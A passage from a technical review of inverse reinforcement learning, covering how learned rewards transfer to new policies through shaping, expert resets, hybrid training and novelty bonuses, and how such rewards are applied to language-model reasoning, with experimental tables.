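Szot and colleagues consider these results consistent with those from the simpler task, but the evidence for BC-IRL is much weaker here. Its new policies did far worse than its original policy, even from the same starts. They tied with f-IRL's from those starts and with exact MaxEnt's from new ones, and BC-IRL's results varied a lot (0.79 ± 0.65). One might expect this from a method that optimises the next update and never trains a policy from the beginning. However, reward learning ran for 15 million steps and retraining for only 5 million, so some of the new policies may have needed longer.

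The researchers compared BC-IRL's reward with two hand-written ones on the same task. A policy trained with a reward only for reaching the goal got no closer to it. BC-IRL's reward worked better, but a reward for each reduction in the distance to the goal worked best. This reward is potential-based shaping with the negative distance as the potential, so someone who knows where the goal is can write a better reward than the learned one in one line of code.

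### Reaching for targets outside the training region

The larger test used a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. The robot had 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations covered targets in a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. The researchers then trained new policies for targets in larger cubes, up to about 21 times the original volume. The table gives success rates in percent.

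| Policy | 0.25 m cube | 0.4 m cube | 0.55 m cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, BC-IRL reward | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| New policy, AIRL reward | 96 | 94 | 34 |
| BC-IRL's original policy | 94 | 70 | 48 |
| AIRL's original policy | 89 | 57 | 38 |
| GAIL's original policy | 88 | 58 | 37 |
| Cloned policy | 86 | 56 | 35 |

In the largest cube, retraining on BC-IRL's reward succeeds more than twice as often as retraining on AIRL's reward or using a cloned policy. Retraining on AIRL's reward is no better than using the cloned policy, the same problem the unshaped DQN had in the household experiment. The result hardly changes when the test leaves out the original cube, with 78% success for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL.

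More demonstrations would probably not have helped AIRL. Its success rate in the largest cube was 42% with 5 demonstrations and 38% with 100 (in a separate set of results), while BC-IRL's was 69% with 5 and 76% with 100. Neither difference is clear given the variation between runs. BC-IRL is more sensitive to its settings. At three of the four reward learning rates that Szot and colleagues tried, raising the policy's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the success rate on the training targets from nearly 100% to between 11% and 28%.

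In a second robot task, three fingers each had to touch a target, and there was only one demonstration. New policies trained on BC-IRL's reward had a final error of about 0.006 with the new starts and targets, compared with 0.012 for those trained on AIRL's.

Failed retraining is harder to diagnose because the same reward can fail with one policy and work with another. Szot and colleagues trained new policies on the frozen rewards and also continued training the original ones. For targets just outside the original cube, AIRL's original policy succeeded 74% of the time before further training. More training on AIRL's reward lowered this to 5%, but a new policy trained on the same reward reached 98%.

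The previous test for a wrong optimum was to keep training a copy of the original policy and see whether it got worse. By that test, AIRL's reward has a wrong optimum, and the new policy might also have drifted towards it with longer training. But the original policy may instead have become too inflexible to learn about the new targets, in which case the problem was not the reward. Comparing the two policies' scores under the learned reward would help to decide between these explanations.

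### Why reward fitting ignores shaping

BC-IRL changes the whole reward. EvIL, by Sapora and colleagues, instead learns a reward with IRL++, leaves it unchanged, and then searches for a potential to add to it.

The search has to be a separate stage because the usual objective gives no reason to prefer one potential over another. In adversarial imitation, the discriminator looks for a reward f that makes the gap

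J(πE, f) − J(π, f)

as large as possible, where J is the expected return, πE is the expert's policy and π is the learner's. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so it cancels. A reward that guides a new learner at every step and one that leads it away from the goal have exactly the same gap.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which is usually unknown. The best substitute is often the critic, a network trained alongside a good policy to estimate values. The critic learns mostly from states that a good policy visits, but a new learner spends most of its time in other states.

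Suppose an expert in the five-cell corridor always starts in cell 3, so its critic has no data from cells 1 and 2. The critic correctly estimates the values of cells 3 and 4 as 9 and 10, but it estimates cell 2 as 11 instead of 8.1. With γ = 0.9, a step right from cell 3 gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and a step left gives 0.9 × 11 − 9 = 0.9. The best policy is still to walk to the bowl, but a beginner trained on this reward first learns to walk away from it.

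### Evolving a potential

EvIL avoids the critic by testing potentials on real learners. It uses an evolution strategy, a search method that tries random changes and moves towards those that work. The potential is a small neural network with parameters w, and each generation has four steps:

1. Make N copies of w and add different random noise, σεᵢ, to each.
2. For each copy, train a new policy on the IRL++ reward shaped with that potential.
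3. Record the policy's return after every update and add these up. The total, Aᵢ, is the area under the learning curve.
4. Change w by (η / Nσ) Σ Aᵢ εᵢ, where η is a step size, so that w moves towards the noise that gave large areas.

The area depends on how fast a policy learns as well as its final performance. A policy whose return climbs steadily to 10 in 20 updates and stays there for another 80 has an area of 900. One that climbs steadily to 10 in 80 updates and stays there for another 20 has an area of 600. Sapora and colleagues add a final term that takes the potential back to its starting value at the end of each episode, so the shaping adds up to zero for every policy. The potential therefore can't increase the area just by adding reward.

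An evolution strategy needs only the final areas, so it does not have to differentiate through training. BC-IRL differentiates through one policy update, while EvIL can account for thousands of updates.

This kind of search can also get a learner out of a trap that ordinary exploration cannot escape. In the long corridor, the goal is 20 cells to the right, and an artefact to the left gives 0.05 per step. Suppose the potential is w times the cell number, with no discount. At w = 0.1, each step right earns an extra 0.1, so walking right earns more than staying at the artefact over any number of steps. Random noise in w is as likely to favour walking right as walking left, and it changes the reward for moving right in all 20 cells at once, whereas epsilon-greedy exploration needed 20 separate steps against the learner's greedy choice.

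### What the search costs and gains

Sapora and colleagues ran 300 generations with 64 candidates each, so finding one potential took 19,200 partial training runs. For Hopper and Walker, each run covered only the first 20% of normal training, so the total is equivalent to about 3,840 full runs.

The paper acknowledges that this would require more training than it saves if all the training happened in the real world. It makes sense when an engineer can run plenty of training in a simulator and wants the final training on a real robot to be short.

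New policies trained on EvIL's reward learned faster in all four tasks than policies trained on the unshaped IRL++ reward. They matched or exceeded the expert in Hopper and Humanoid. In Ant, they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on a standard IRL reward, though part of that difference comes from IRL++.

Sapora and colleagues also tried the expert's critic as the potential. It helped in Ant but made learning worse in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They suspect that the critic was inaccurate in the states that beginners visit, and that the mismatch was smaller in Ant. This would not explain the low scores that Fu and colleagues got with shaping in the household experiment. Their potential was an optimal value function that came from a known map, so it should have been accurate everywhere.

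The evolved potentials still helped when the environment changed. In the tests with random moves and altered limbs, EvIL beat both IRL++ and behavioural cloning, although it had evolved its potentials on the original robots. Final scores improved as well as learning speed. Since shaping doesn't change the best policy, the unshaped learners must either have been stuck or have needed more time.

### Shaping cannot repair a wrong optimum

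EvIL uses the learned reward to measure the area under the training curve, because the true reward is unknown. If the artefact in the long corridor gives 0.5 per step, the robot gets more reward by loitering there than by reaching the goal. The potential with the largest area is then the one that gets the robot to the artefact fastest, so EvIL would make the reward easier to learn from but worsen the robot's behaviour.

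Scoring only the start of training can also favour a potential that leads the learner quickly to a poor policy over one that leads it more slowly to a good one. Suppose that, with the original artefact of 0.05 per step, one potential leads the learner to loiter almost at once for a return of 1.5, while another gets it to the goal after a quarter of its training. A search that scores only the first fifth of training will prefer the first potential. For Ant and Humanoid, Sapora and colleagues doubled the scored part of training in the last 100 generations, which reduces this risk.

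*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) describes a search that trains agents on a reward network and minimises the number of steps they need to solve the real environment. One version allows only potential-based shaping, and others have fewer restrictions. Such a search would reject a reward that leads to the wrong behaviour, but it requires a way to tell when an agent has solved the task, which demonstrations alone don't provide.

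A language model can also supply the shaping. *GRACE* (2025) uses one to write the reward as code that explains the demonstrations. Policies trained on this reward sometimes failed because it was poorly shaped. Asking the language model to add shaping terms made learning much faster and improved final performance. However, such terms may change which policy is best unless they are potential-based.

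### Labelling states by success and failure

Searching for a well-shaped reward takes a lot of computation, so some researchers instead record which attempts succeeded and which failed, and train the reward to be higher in states that lead to success.

TW-CRL (time-weighted contrastive reward learning), by Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), labels each state according to how late it comes in an attempt. A late state in a successful attempt is probably close to the goal. A late state in a failed one may be a dead end, such as the floor after a robot has knocked an object off the table. (Li and colleagues call dead ends "trap states". They are features of the task, unlike the traps that come from a learned reward.) In an attempt of T steps, the weight of the state at step t is

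w(t) = 1 − (1 − (e^(αt) − 1) / (e^(αT) − 1))ᵗ,

where α sets how steeply the weight rises. The label is +w(t) in a success and −w(t) in a failure, and a neural network learns to predict the labels. With T = 10 and α = 0.3, the weight is 0.08 at step 2, 0.63 at step 5 and nearly 1 at step 8.

The method starts with only successful demonstrations. It fits the reward, trains a policy on it, adds the policy's successes and failures to the data, and repeats. For each task, the table compares the method's average true return with that of the best of six other methods.

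| Task | TW-CRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 273 | 208 (AIRL) |
| Maze with dead ends and a shortcut | 253 | 196 (SASR) |
| Maze with dead ends, no shortcut | 201 | 114 (GAIL) |
| MountainCar | 94.2 | 94.0 (SASR) |
| HumanoidStand | 144,690 | 135,390 (MERIT) |
| Ant | 2,426 | 1,872 (AIRL) |
| Robot arm, reaching | −6.0 | −6.0 (maximum entropy) |
| Robot arm, pushing | −35 | −76 (MERIT) |

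SASR also learns from failures, and MERIT is a recent IRL method. In the maze with a shortcut, the demonstrations all followed the main path. GAIL, AIRL and maximum-entropy IRL gave high rewards only along that path, but TW-CRL's policy could find the shortcut.

Li and colleagues then let the goal appear in parts of this maze that the demonstrations had not covered. With 13 possible goal cells instead of one, TW-CRL's return fell from 253 to 221, AIRL's from 160 to 58 and GAIL's from 159 to 55. An ordinary reinforcement learner without demonstrations scored 168, so once the goal could move, imitating the expert with AIRL or GAIL was worse than using no demonstrations.

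These experiments don't test retraining. TW-CRL's policy trained alongside the reward, which kept receiving new successes and failures from the altered maze, and no one froze the reward and trained a new policy on it. The comparison is also uneven, because TW-CRL has to know which attempts succeeded. In tasks with no clear success, such as Ant, it counts an attempt as successful if the true return exceeds a chosen threshold. An engineer with only demonstrations could not do this.

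It is also unclear how gradually the labels rise. Li and colleagues list α = 2 and T = 300 for the mazes. If t is the plain step number, the weight is 0.52 three steps before the end, 0.01 five steps before the end and nearly zero before that. Any slope over a longer distance would then have to come from the neural network's smoothing. Using labels of +1 and −1 for all states made learning slower, so the weighting does help.

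Li and colleagues say that α and the threshold need careful tuning for each task. They also say that the method is poorly suited to repetitive movements such as HalfCheetah's running, where a late state is no closer to a goal than an early one.

### Dense rewards for tasks with stages

In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) aimed to learn rewards that new policies could reuse, and tested them by retraining. A GAIL discriminator eventually outputs one half everywhere, so they trained theirs to separate successful attempts from failed ones. They stored past attempts so that the data would still contain failures to tell apart from successes, however good the learner became.

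They also divided each task into stages. To open a cabinet door, a robot has to grasp the handle, pull the door open and then let the door come to rest. The engineer writes a short test for whether the robot has reached each stage. Each stage k has its own discriminator Dₖ, which learns to separate attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not. The reward for arriving in state s' during stage k is

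R(s') = k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ(s')).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the reward per step is between −0.33 and 0.33 in stage 0, between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1, and so on. The discriminator provides a slope within each stage, but the reward per step is always higher in a later stage, even if the discriminator responds to an artefact.

This protection depends on the episode continuing after success. With three stages and the researchers' discount of 0.8, staying in the last stage forever gives a return of up to 2.33 / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 11.7. If success ended the episode with a single reward of 3, the robot would do better by never finishing.

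Mu and colleagues learned rewards on one set of objects, froze them, and trained new policies on objects that were not in that set.

| Task | Objects for learning the reward | Objects for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and move it | 74 | about 1,600 |
| Turn on a tap | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

The new policies did better than policies rewarded only with the stage number k, which had limited success. In the pick-and-place and tap tasks, they did about as well as policies trained on hand-written rewards. The hand-written reward for the cabinet task took over a month to design and has more than 100 lines of code and 20 adjustable numbers, while the stage tests for the same task take seven lines.

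Two other reward-learning methods, VICE-RAQ and ORIL, had no success on any task. VICE-RAQ trains a classifier to separate successful final states from all other states, which gives a robot that is far from success very little guidance. ORIL learns its reward from a fixed dataset and never corrects it in response to what the learner does. Mu and colleagues say that the new policies easily exploited the reward's flaws.

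They also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered for pick-and-place. One version used an ordinary GAIL discriminator and added the stage number to its reward during retraining, with several weightings. The other kept the success-and-failure discriminator but dropped the stages. In both versions, the policy trained alongside the reward ended up about as good as the full method's, but the frozen reward could not train a new policy. For this task, neither the stages nor a discriminator that stays informative was enough on its own.

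Simpler tasks did not need stages. In one, an agent had to pass through gates between rooms to reach a goal. Mu and colleagues learned a reward on one map, moved the gates, and trained a new DQN on the frozen reward. This DQN solved the new map, while a DQN rewarded only for reaching the goal did poorly. The learned reward depended on the agent's position, the goal's position and the nine squares around the agent. It favoured moving towards the goal's room, and steered the agent through a gate whenever one was in view.

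This is close to what Fu and colleagues wanted in the simulated houses, where the DQN mostly failed. But here the map had only 17 by 17 squares, the agent knew the goal's coordinates, and the environment reported every success during reward learning. In the houses, the problem was to learn a reward that could identify success from a command and a camera view.

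## Helping the new policy reach the goal

The methods so far change the reward. An engineer can also keep the reward frozen and change where the learner goes, by starting its episodes closer to the goal, adding the expert's data to its training, or rewarding it for reaching new places. The DQN in the household experiment would probably have needed such help even with a perfect reward, since it also failed on most tasks with the much cleaner regressed reward.

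### Starting from states the expert visited

An expert reset places the learner in a state from a demonstration instead of the usual starting state. This helps in the long corridor because the robot normally starts in cell 0, beside an artefact worth 0.05 per step, and once it settles there it almost never reaches the goal in cell +20.

Suppose a demonstration goes straight from cell 0 to the goal. The engineer can train the robot on the last step first:

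1. Place the robot in cell 19 with one step left and try both actions. Stepping right earns 10 and stepping left earns nothing, so the policy for the last step becomes "right".
2. Place it in cell 18 with two steps left. Try both actions, each time following the policy already learned for the last step. Right earns 10 again.
3. Do the same for each earlier cell, back to cell 0.

This takes two episodes per cell, or 40 episodes and 420 moves in total. By the time the robot starts next to the artefact, it has learned all the later steps, so going right earns 10. Staying at the artefact for the 20 steps available would earn at most 1.

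The backward procedure is an older algorithm called policy search by dynamic programming. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, built it into reward learning, where the learner faces a new exploration problem each time the reward changes. They proved that in the worst case, ordinary IRL needs a number of moves that grows as Aᵀ, where A is the number of actions and T the length of an episode. With expert resets, each round of training needs at most on the order of

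log(|Π||F| / δ) · T³A² / ε²

moves. Here |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, ε is the training error the engineer will accept, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The backward procedure has T rounds, so the total grows as T⁴. With two actions, doubling the episode from 20 to 40 steps multiplies Aᵀ by about a million and T⁴ by 16.

The disadvantage is that small errors can add up faster. If the average training error is ε̄, the final policy can fall short of the expert by as much as ε̄T², while the corresponding bound for ordinary IRL grows only linearly with T. A robot that trains only from the expert's states gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In the corridor, a robot that slips into cell −1 may never have learned to leave, and the artefact rewards it for staying.

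Swamy and colleagues therefore also tested FILTER, in which only some episodes begin with an expert reset. Resetting half the time worked best for simulated walking robots, which also had to learn to get moving from a standstill, but resetting every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder. In four of five environments, FILTER learned faster than the same method without resets.

These experiments used resets while the reward was still changing. But policy search by dynamic programming was designed for a known reward, so an engineer could apply it directly to a frozen reward.

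### Starting next to the goal

A reverse curriculum needs only one example of the finished task. Florensa and colleagues place the robot in the goal state and let it make up to 50 random moves. The states it passes through become the first starting points for training. The method then keeps the starting points from which the robot succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time and makes more random moves from those to find new ones, gradually starting the robot farther from the goal. It also reuses some earlier starting points so that the robot doesn't forget how to reach the goal from them.

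The engineer must be able to reset the robot to any state, and the robot must be able to get from the goal to the starting states and back through random moves. This rules out tasks with steps the robot can't undo.

Florensa and colleagues tested the reverse curriculum on a simulated arm with seven joints. When episodes started anywhere in the region around the goal, the arm learned to put a ring on a peg from about 10% of starting positions and to turn a key in a lock from about 2%. These were mostly positions where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. With the reverse curriculum, the arm succeeded from a wide range of positions further away.

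Florensa and colleagues had rewarded the policy only for finishing the task. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal made little difference to the ring task but made the key task much harder to learn. The arm has to insert the key, turn it clockwise, push it forward and turn it back, so reducing the distance is often a mistake. They found that the penalty pulled the policy towards a poor local optimum. Misleading rewards far from the goal can therefore still hinder a learner that uses a reverse curriculum, and a learned reward could cause the same problem.

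With a learned reward, the method also needs a new way to choose starting points, because there is no signal that the robot has succeeded. The engineer could count an episode as a success if its learned return is close to the expert's, but a large artefact would then cause failures to be counted as successes.

### Training on the expert's data

The engineer can label the expert's moves with rewards from the frozen reward function and add them to the replay buffer, the store of past moves that a DQN trains on. The corridor demonstration has 20 moves, and the last earns 10. Suppose there is no discount and each update completely replaces the old estimate. Replaying the moves once from last to first then sets the value of stepping right to 10 in all 20 cells before the robot has moved. Loitering at the artefact is worth at most 1.5, so the robot walks to the goal.

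A neural network may overestimate the value of actions the expert never took. The robot discovers these errors by trying those actions, so it needs its own data as well as the expert's. *Hybrid* reinforcement learning trains on both.

Ren, Swamy and colleagues used this approach while learning a reward in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They argue that the learner doesn't have to find the best policy for each reward, only one that scores as well as the expert on average, so it can concentrate on behaviour like the expert's and skip much of the search. One version, HyPE, mixes the two sets of data. Another, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment and performs expert resets inside it, so nobody has to reset the real robot.

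The hardest test was a large maze for a four-legged robot. Ordinary IRL and FILTER scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did worse than a cloned policy. With expert resets, it beat the cloned policy. HyPER beat the cloned policy without resets in the real environment, and it needed about a tenth as many moves to match that policy as HyPE with resets did.

FILTER's result of zero is surprising because the 2023 paper reported record results for it in similar mazes. Ren and colleagues, who include everyone on the 2023 team, explain that the strongest of those results also used expert data in training, which the earlier paper did not mention. The 2023 maze results are therefore not evidence that resets alone work.

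*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested adding expert data to the replay buffer, without using resets, on four simulated robots. With the data, the learners reached 90% of the expert's score after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 moves. Without it, one learner took 331 rounds instead of 299, and the other three had not reached 90% by the end of training.

Ren and colleagues' guarantee covers a series of rewards, so if the learner matches the expert's score by doing something wrong, a later reward can penalise it. When the reward is frozen, no later reward can correct this, so matching the expert's score guarantees much less. In the corridor with the larger artefact of 0.5 per step, for example, a robot that never leaves the artefact outscores the expert.

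Another option is a warm start, in which the new policy begins as a copy of a cloned one. The clone doesn't have to be good, since even a policy that steps right 75% of the time reaches the corridor's goal in about one episode in five. A DQN chooses actions from its value estimates, so it has no separate policy to initialize this way, but the engineer could let the clone collect the DQN's first episodes.

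The engineer can also penalise the learner for moving away from the clone during training. Ren and colleagues warn that this penalty can make the learner blend different ways of doing a task. If the expert sometimes passes a table on the left and sometimes on the right, the learner may walk into the table. A clone may also be of little use in a new place, as it was in the household experiment.

### Rewarding new places

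Novelty bonuses need no demonstrations. They add a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which encourages the learner to leave familiar ones.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested two of them on a task that resembles a trap. An agent has to find an invisible path across a grid in at most 128 steps. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it has to remember where the path goes. Reaching the end earns 1. The researchers then altered the reward in ways that left the best policy unchanged:

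- A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path.
- A distractor reward of 0.1/128 for returning to a familiar tile, which can add up to at most 0.1 in an episode.
- A helpful reward of 0.1 for progress along the path.

The table shows success rates in percent for agents with one type of memory network, RetNet, averaged over ten runs.

| Reward | No bonus | E3B bonus | NovelD bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
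| Reaching the end only | 16 | 56 | 53 |
| With the penalty | 0 | 55 | 57 |
| With the distractor | 7 | 55 | 53 |
| With the helpful reward | 75 | 61 | 78 |

The distractor works much like an artefact near the starting point. It cuts the success rate by more than half, and either bonus removes the effect. The penalty is even more harmful, and none of the six types of network in the study succeeded with it. In the corridor, a mistaken penalty in cells −1 and −2 made the goal easier to find because those cells lay in the wrong direction. Here the penalty falls on the moves the agent needs to explore, so the agent learns to avoid them.

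Two results show the limits of bonuses. Agents with simpler memory networks (GRU and LSTM) reached only 17% to 19% with a bonus and no other change to the reward, because an agent that can't remember the path gains little from finding it. When the reward already guided agents well, E3B made them perform worse in most cases. Malegaonkar and colleagues designed all these rewards by hand, so the experiment doesn't test the irregular errors of a learned reward.

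A bonus can also create a new trap. Suppose each new cell in the corridor earns 0.1 and the count of visited cells resets every episode. Walking left for 30 steps earns 3.1, including 0.1 from the artefact. Walking right earns 12, but a learner that has already settled on walking left has to cross many familiar cells before it discovers this. A bonus that fades over the whole of training avoids this trap, because the cells on the left eventually stop being new.

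Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that bonuses of this kind can change which policy is best, because they aren't potential-based shaping. An engineer should reduce the bonus to zero before training ends and judge the policy without it.

A related approach, optimism, raises the estimated value of untried actions, as high initial values do in a table. Optimism can draw the agent towards a state it has never visited, whereas a novelty bonus takes effect only after the agent has reached a new state. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an optimistic method learned fastest and performed best at the end of training in four small classic environments. In one of them, Deepsea, the agent has to stay optimistic for a long time to find the large reward. Random network distillation, a well-known novelty bonus, failed to find the best policy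 there in most runs.

Entropy terms reward the policy for keeping its actions random. This can stop a learner from settling on an artefact too early, but it doesn't guide the learner towards the goal. In the corridor, even a completely random policy rarely reaches the goal.

### Little evidence from frozen rewards

Researchers have rarely tested these methods on a frozen reward learned from demonstrations. The studies of expert resets and expert data used them while the reward was still being learned, and the studies of reverse curricula and novelty bonuses used hand-written rewards. Sapora and colleagues, who did retrain policies on frozen rewards, say that expert resets and hybrid training address a separate problem and would be easy to combine with their own method.

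Closer evidence on exploration bonuses comes from work on rewards learned from preferences. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that one earlier type of bonus doesn't change which policies training can produce. However, that bonus is part of fitting the reward, so the result doesn't show what a bonus would do after the reward is frozen.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could train new policies on the same frozen IRL rewards, using ordinary exploration, expert resets, expert data or a novelty bonus, and compare the policies' returns under both the learned and the true rewards.

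### When there are no demonstrations in the new environment

Relying on expert resets or expert data seems to defeat the purpose of transferring the reward. Engineers learn a reward so that they can use it where they have no demonstrations. If they had demonstrations in the new house, they could clone a policy or fit a new reward there.

When retraining fails in the original environment, as it did with Sapora and colleagues' standard rewards, this doesn't matter because the demonstrations are still available. In a new environment, the methods need different things.

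| Method | Needed from the expert | Resets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert resets | States along the route | To those states |
| Reverse curriculum | One finished state | To any state |
| Expert data in replay (HyPE) | States and actions | To the usual start |
| HyPER | States and actions | To the usual start, and to expert states inside a learned model |
| Novelty bonus or optimism | Nothing | To the usual start |

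A single demonstration may be enough for resets even if it is too little to learn a reward from. One walk along the corridor provided all the starting points the robot needed. Outside a simulator, though, the resets may be impossible. A person can carry a household robot to another room, but *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that nobody can place a robot in mid-air halfway through a backflip.

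Old demonstrations can also mislead in a new environment. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) put a barrier across the expert's route through a maze, so the learner had to find a different one. Resetting the learner to the expert's states wasted training on places it couldn't reach. Their method, GUITAR, instead reset the learner to states from a policy it could follow. Of the methods that learned by interacting with the maze, only GUITAR solved it.

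In another test, the learner's limbs had different lengths from the expert's, so expert resets were impossible, but GUITAR still learned faster than ordinary IRL. The reset states in these experiments came from the best policy available to the learner, so someone had already solved the task. An engineer with a new robot would have to use less helpful data, such as recordings of the robot moving without a particular goal. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that such data can help if it covers the states a good policy would visit.

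An engineer who has a simulator of the new environment may not need an expert. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches by returning to states already visited and exploring further from the most promising ones, then trains a policy on the best trajectories found. The method solved maze navigation with a four-legged robot and difficult tasks with a robotic hand from camera images and sparse rewards, without demonstrations. On hard exploration benchmarks, it needed about a tenth as many moves as standard novelty methods.

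### When exploration finds a wrong optimum

A learner that explores more widely is also more likely to find places where the learned reward is much too high. In the household experiment, the IRL reward had a wrong optimum on about 64% of tasks in new houses. On those tasks, perfect exploration would have led the DQN to the wrong optimum.

In the corridor with two artefacts, a novelty bonus can likewise get the robot away from the small one near the start, but the robot may then find the large one in cells −15 and −16.

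Expert resets and expert data carry less of this risk, because they direct exploration towards the expert's route. Suppose the robot has used them to learn to step right in every cell. With ε = 0.1, its chance of wandering as far as cell −15 in an episode is about 7 × 10⁻²⁰, so the weak exploration that earlier kept it from the goal also makes it very unlikely to find the wrong optimum.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes further and gives low value estimates to actions missing from the data. This discourages the learner from exploring away from the expert's route, but the learner can still use its own data to practise recovering from mistakes. With a frozen reward, the same pessimism could keep a policy away from spurious peaks. But it would also discourage the learner from looking for a new route if a wall had moved, and finding new routes is one of the main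 reasons to transfer a reward instead of a policy.

It may also be worth letting the learner explore widely in a simulator to find wrong optima before anyone uses the reward on a real robot.

In the original environment, the engineer can then unfreeze the reward and add the bad behaviour to the learner's side of the training data, so that training lowers the reward for that behaviour. This may not work in a new house, because the expert's data come from the old one. A discriminator could tell the two sets of data apart by the house alone, without learning what the robot did wrong.

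## Rewards learned from demonstrations in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action determines the next state, because the new token is added to the end of the text. A demonstration is an expert's answer, sometimes with the reasoning that led to it. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train on such answers, is behavioural cloning. It raises the probability of each expert token given the text before it.

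Engineers can instead infer a reward from the expert's answers and train the model on that. (Many language models also train on rewards learned from preferences, which Yu and colleagues class separately.)

### Starting from a pretrained model

The DQN in the simulated houses had to find its goals from scratch, whereas a language model starts with what it learned from a large body of text. This makes exploration far easier. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

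The random walk in the long corridor reached the goal about once in 5,200 episodes. Pretrained models succeed far more often. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports results for several of them before any further training. On Countdown, a puzzle where the player has to make 24 from four given numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 2.0% of the time. If it had the same chance on every puzzle, 16 attempts at one puzzle would include a success 28% of the time. On DeepMath, a collection of harder maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 44.2% of the time.

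The starting model also enters the mathematics. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model π_ref. For a question q and an answer a, the best policy is then

π(a | q) ∝ π_ref(a | q) exp(r(a, q) / β).

This is the maximum-entropy model with the pretrained model's probabilities built in. Raising a correct answer from 2% to 50% means multiplying its odds by 49, which takes a reward advantage of 3.9β. Raising an answer from one in a billion to 50% takes 20.7β. In practice, training would probably not raise it that far whatever its reward, because the model learns only from answers it has sampled.

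In principle, the penalty also limits how far a model can exploit errors in the reward, but the usual weights are too small to help much. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.001, with rewards between 0 and 1. At that weight, a spurious advantage of 0.02 would in theory multiply an answer's odds by e²⁰, or about 500 million.

A good starting point is not enough if the reward is uninformative. In one comparison, Cai and colleagues rewarded the model according to the probability it assigned to the expert's answer after its own reasoning. On Countdown, this raised accuracy only from 2.0% to 2.2%. They suspect the model's probabilities carried too little information.

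### Scoring a solution token by token

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to written reasoning. The discriminator is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives each token a probability D of belonging to a good solution. The reward is log D − log(1 − D).

A discriminator trained to separate expert text from the model's text could do so by writing style alone. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also label the model's own solutions as good when they reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with planted errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.

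In a test on school maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding the answer check raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding planted errors raised the correlation further, to 0.54. The check compares the model's answer with the expert's, so when the expert is right, it is the same test as marking against an answer key. The method needs no separate verifier, but much of its success may come from having the right answers.

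The researchers tried three versions of the reward. The dense version scores every token, the interval version scores every 15th, and the sparse version scores only the last. In the interval and sparse versions, each score also applies to the unscored tokens before it.

The policy trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It writes eight solutions to each question, and each solution's reward is the average of its token rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then uses this single score to make every token in the solution more or less likely. So even the dense reward does not guide the policy step by step, unlike the shaped reward in the corridor.

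### Why an under-trained discriminator is easy to exploit

If the discriminator gets only one update for each policy update, the policy can start producing new kinds of solution before the discriminator has learned which of them are bad. The scores for these solutions are then partly noise, and training favours whichever ones happen to score too high.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. Suppose eight solutions are equally good and their scores differ only by noise of about 0.01. The division makes that noise as large as a real difference in quality would be. As with ε-greedy exploration, even a tiny error can then determine what the learner does. Cai and colleagues left the division out of their version of GRPO because they found it introduced bias.

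Fanconi and colleagues use three measures to keep the reward reliable:

- Two replay buffers store good and bad solutions from the 50 most recent batches. The discriminator trains on a mixture of these, so it continues to see mistakes that the policy has only recently stopped making.
- The discriminator gets three updates for every policy update, which helps it keep up.
- Token rewards have an upper and a lower limit. A token with D = 0.9999 would otherwise earn 9.2, enough to distort the average for a short solution.

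Clipping made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model scored between 52% and 58% on the school maths problems at every limit they tried, and 58% with no limit. A limit of 5 leaves an error of 0.05 unchanged, so clipping would not remove the kind of small artefact that trapped the robot in the corridor. They did not test the other two measures separately.

### Comparison with fine-tuning and outcome rewards

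The main experiments used three open models on three sets of questions. GSM8K contains school maths problems with solutions written by people. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with up to ten options each, and MedReason contains medical exam questions. Language models wrote the demonstrations for MMLU-Pro and MedReason. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on held-out questions. The outcome reward comes from a program that checks the final answer.

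| Questions | Model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
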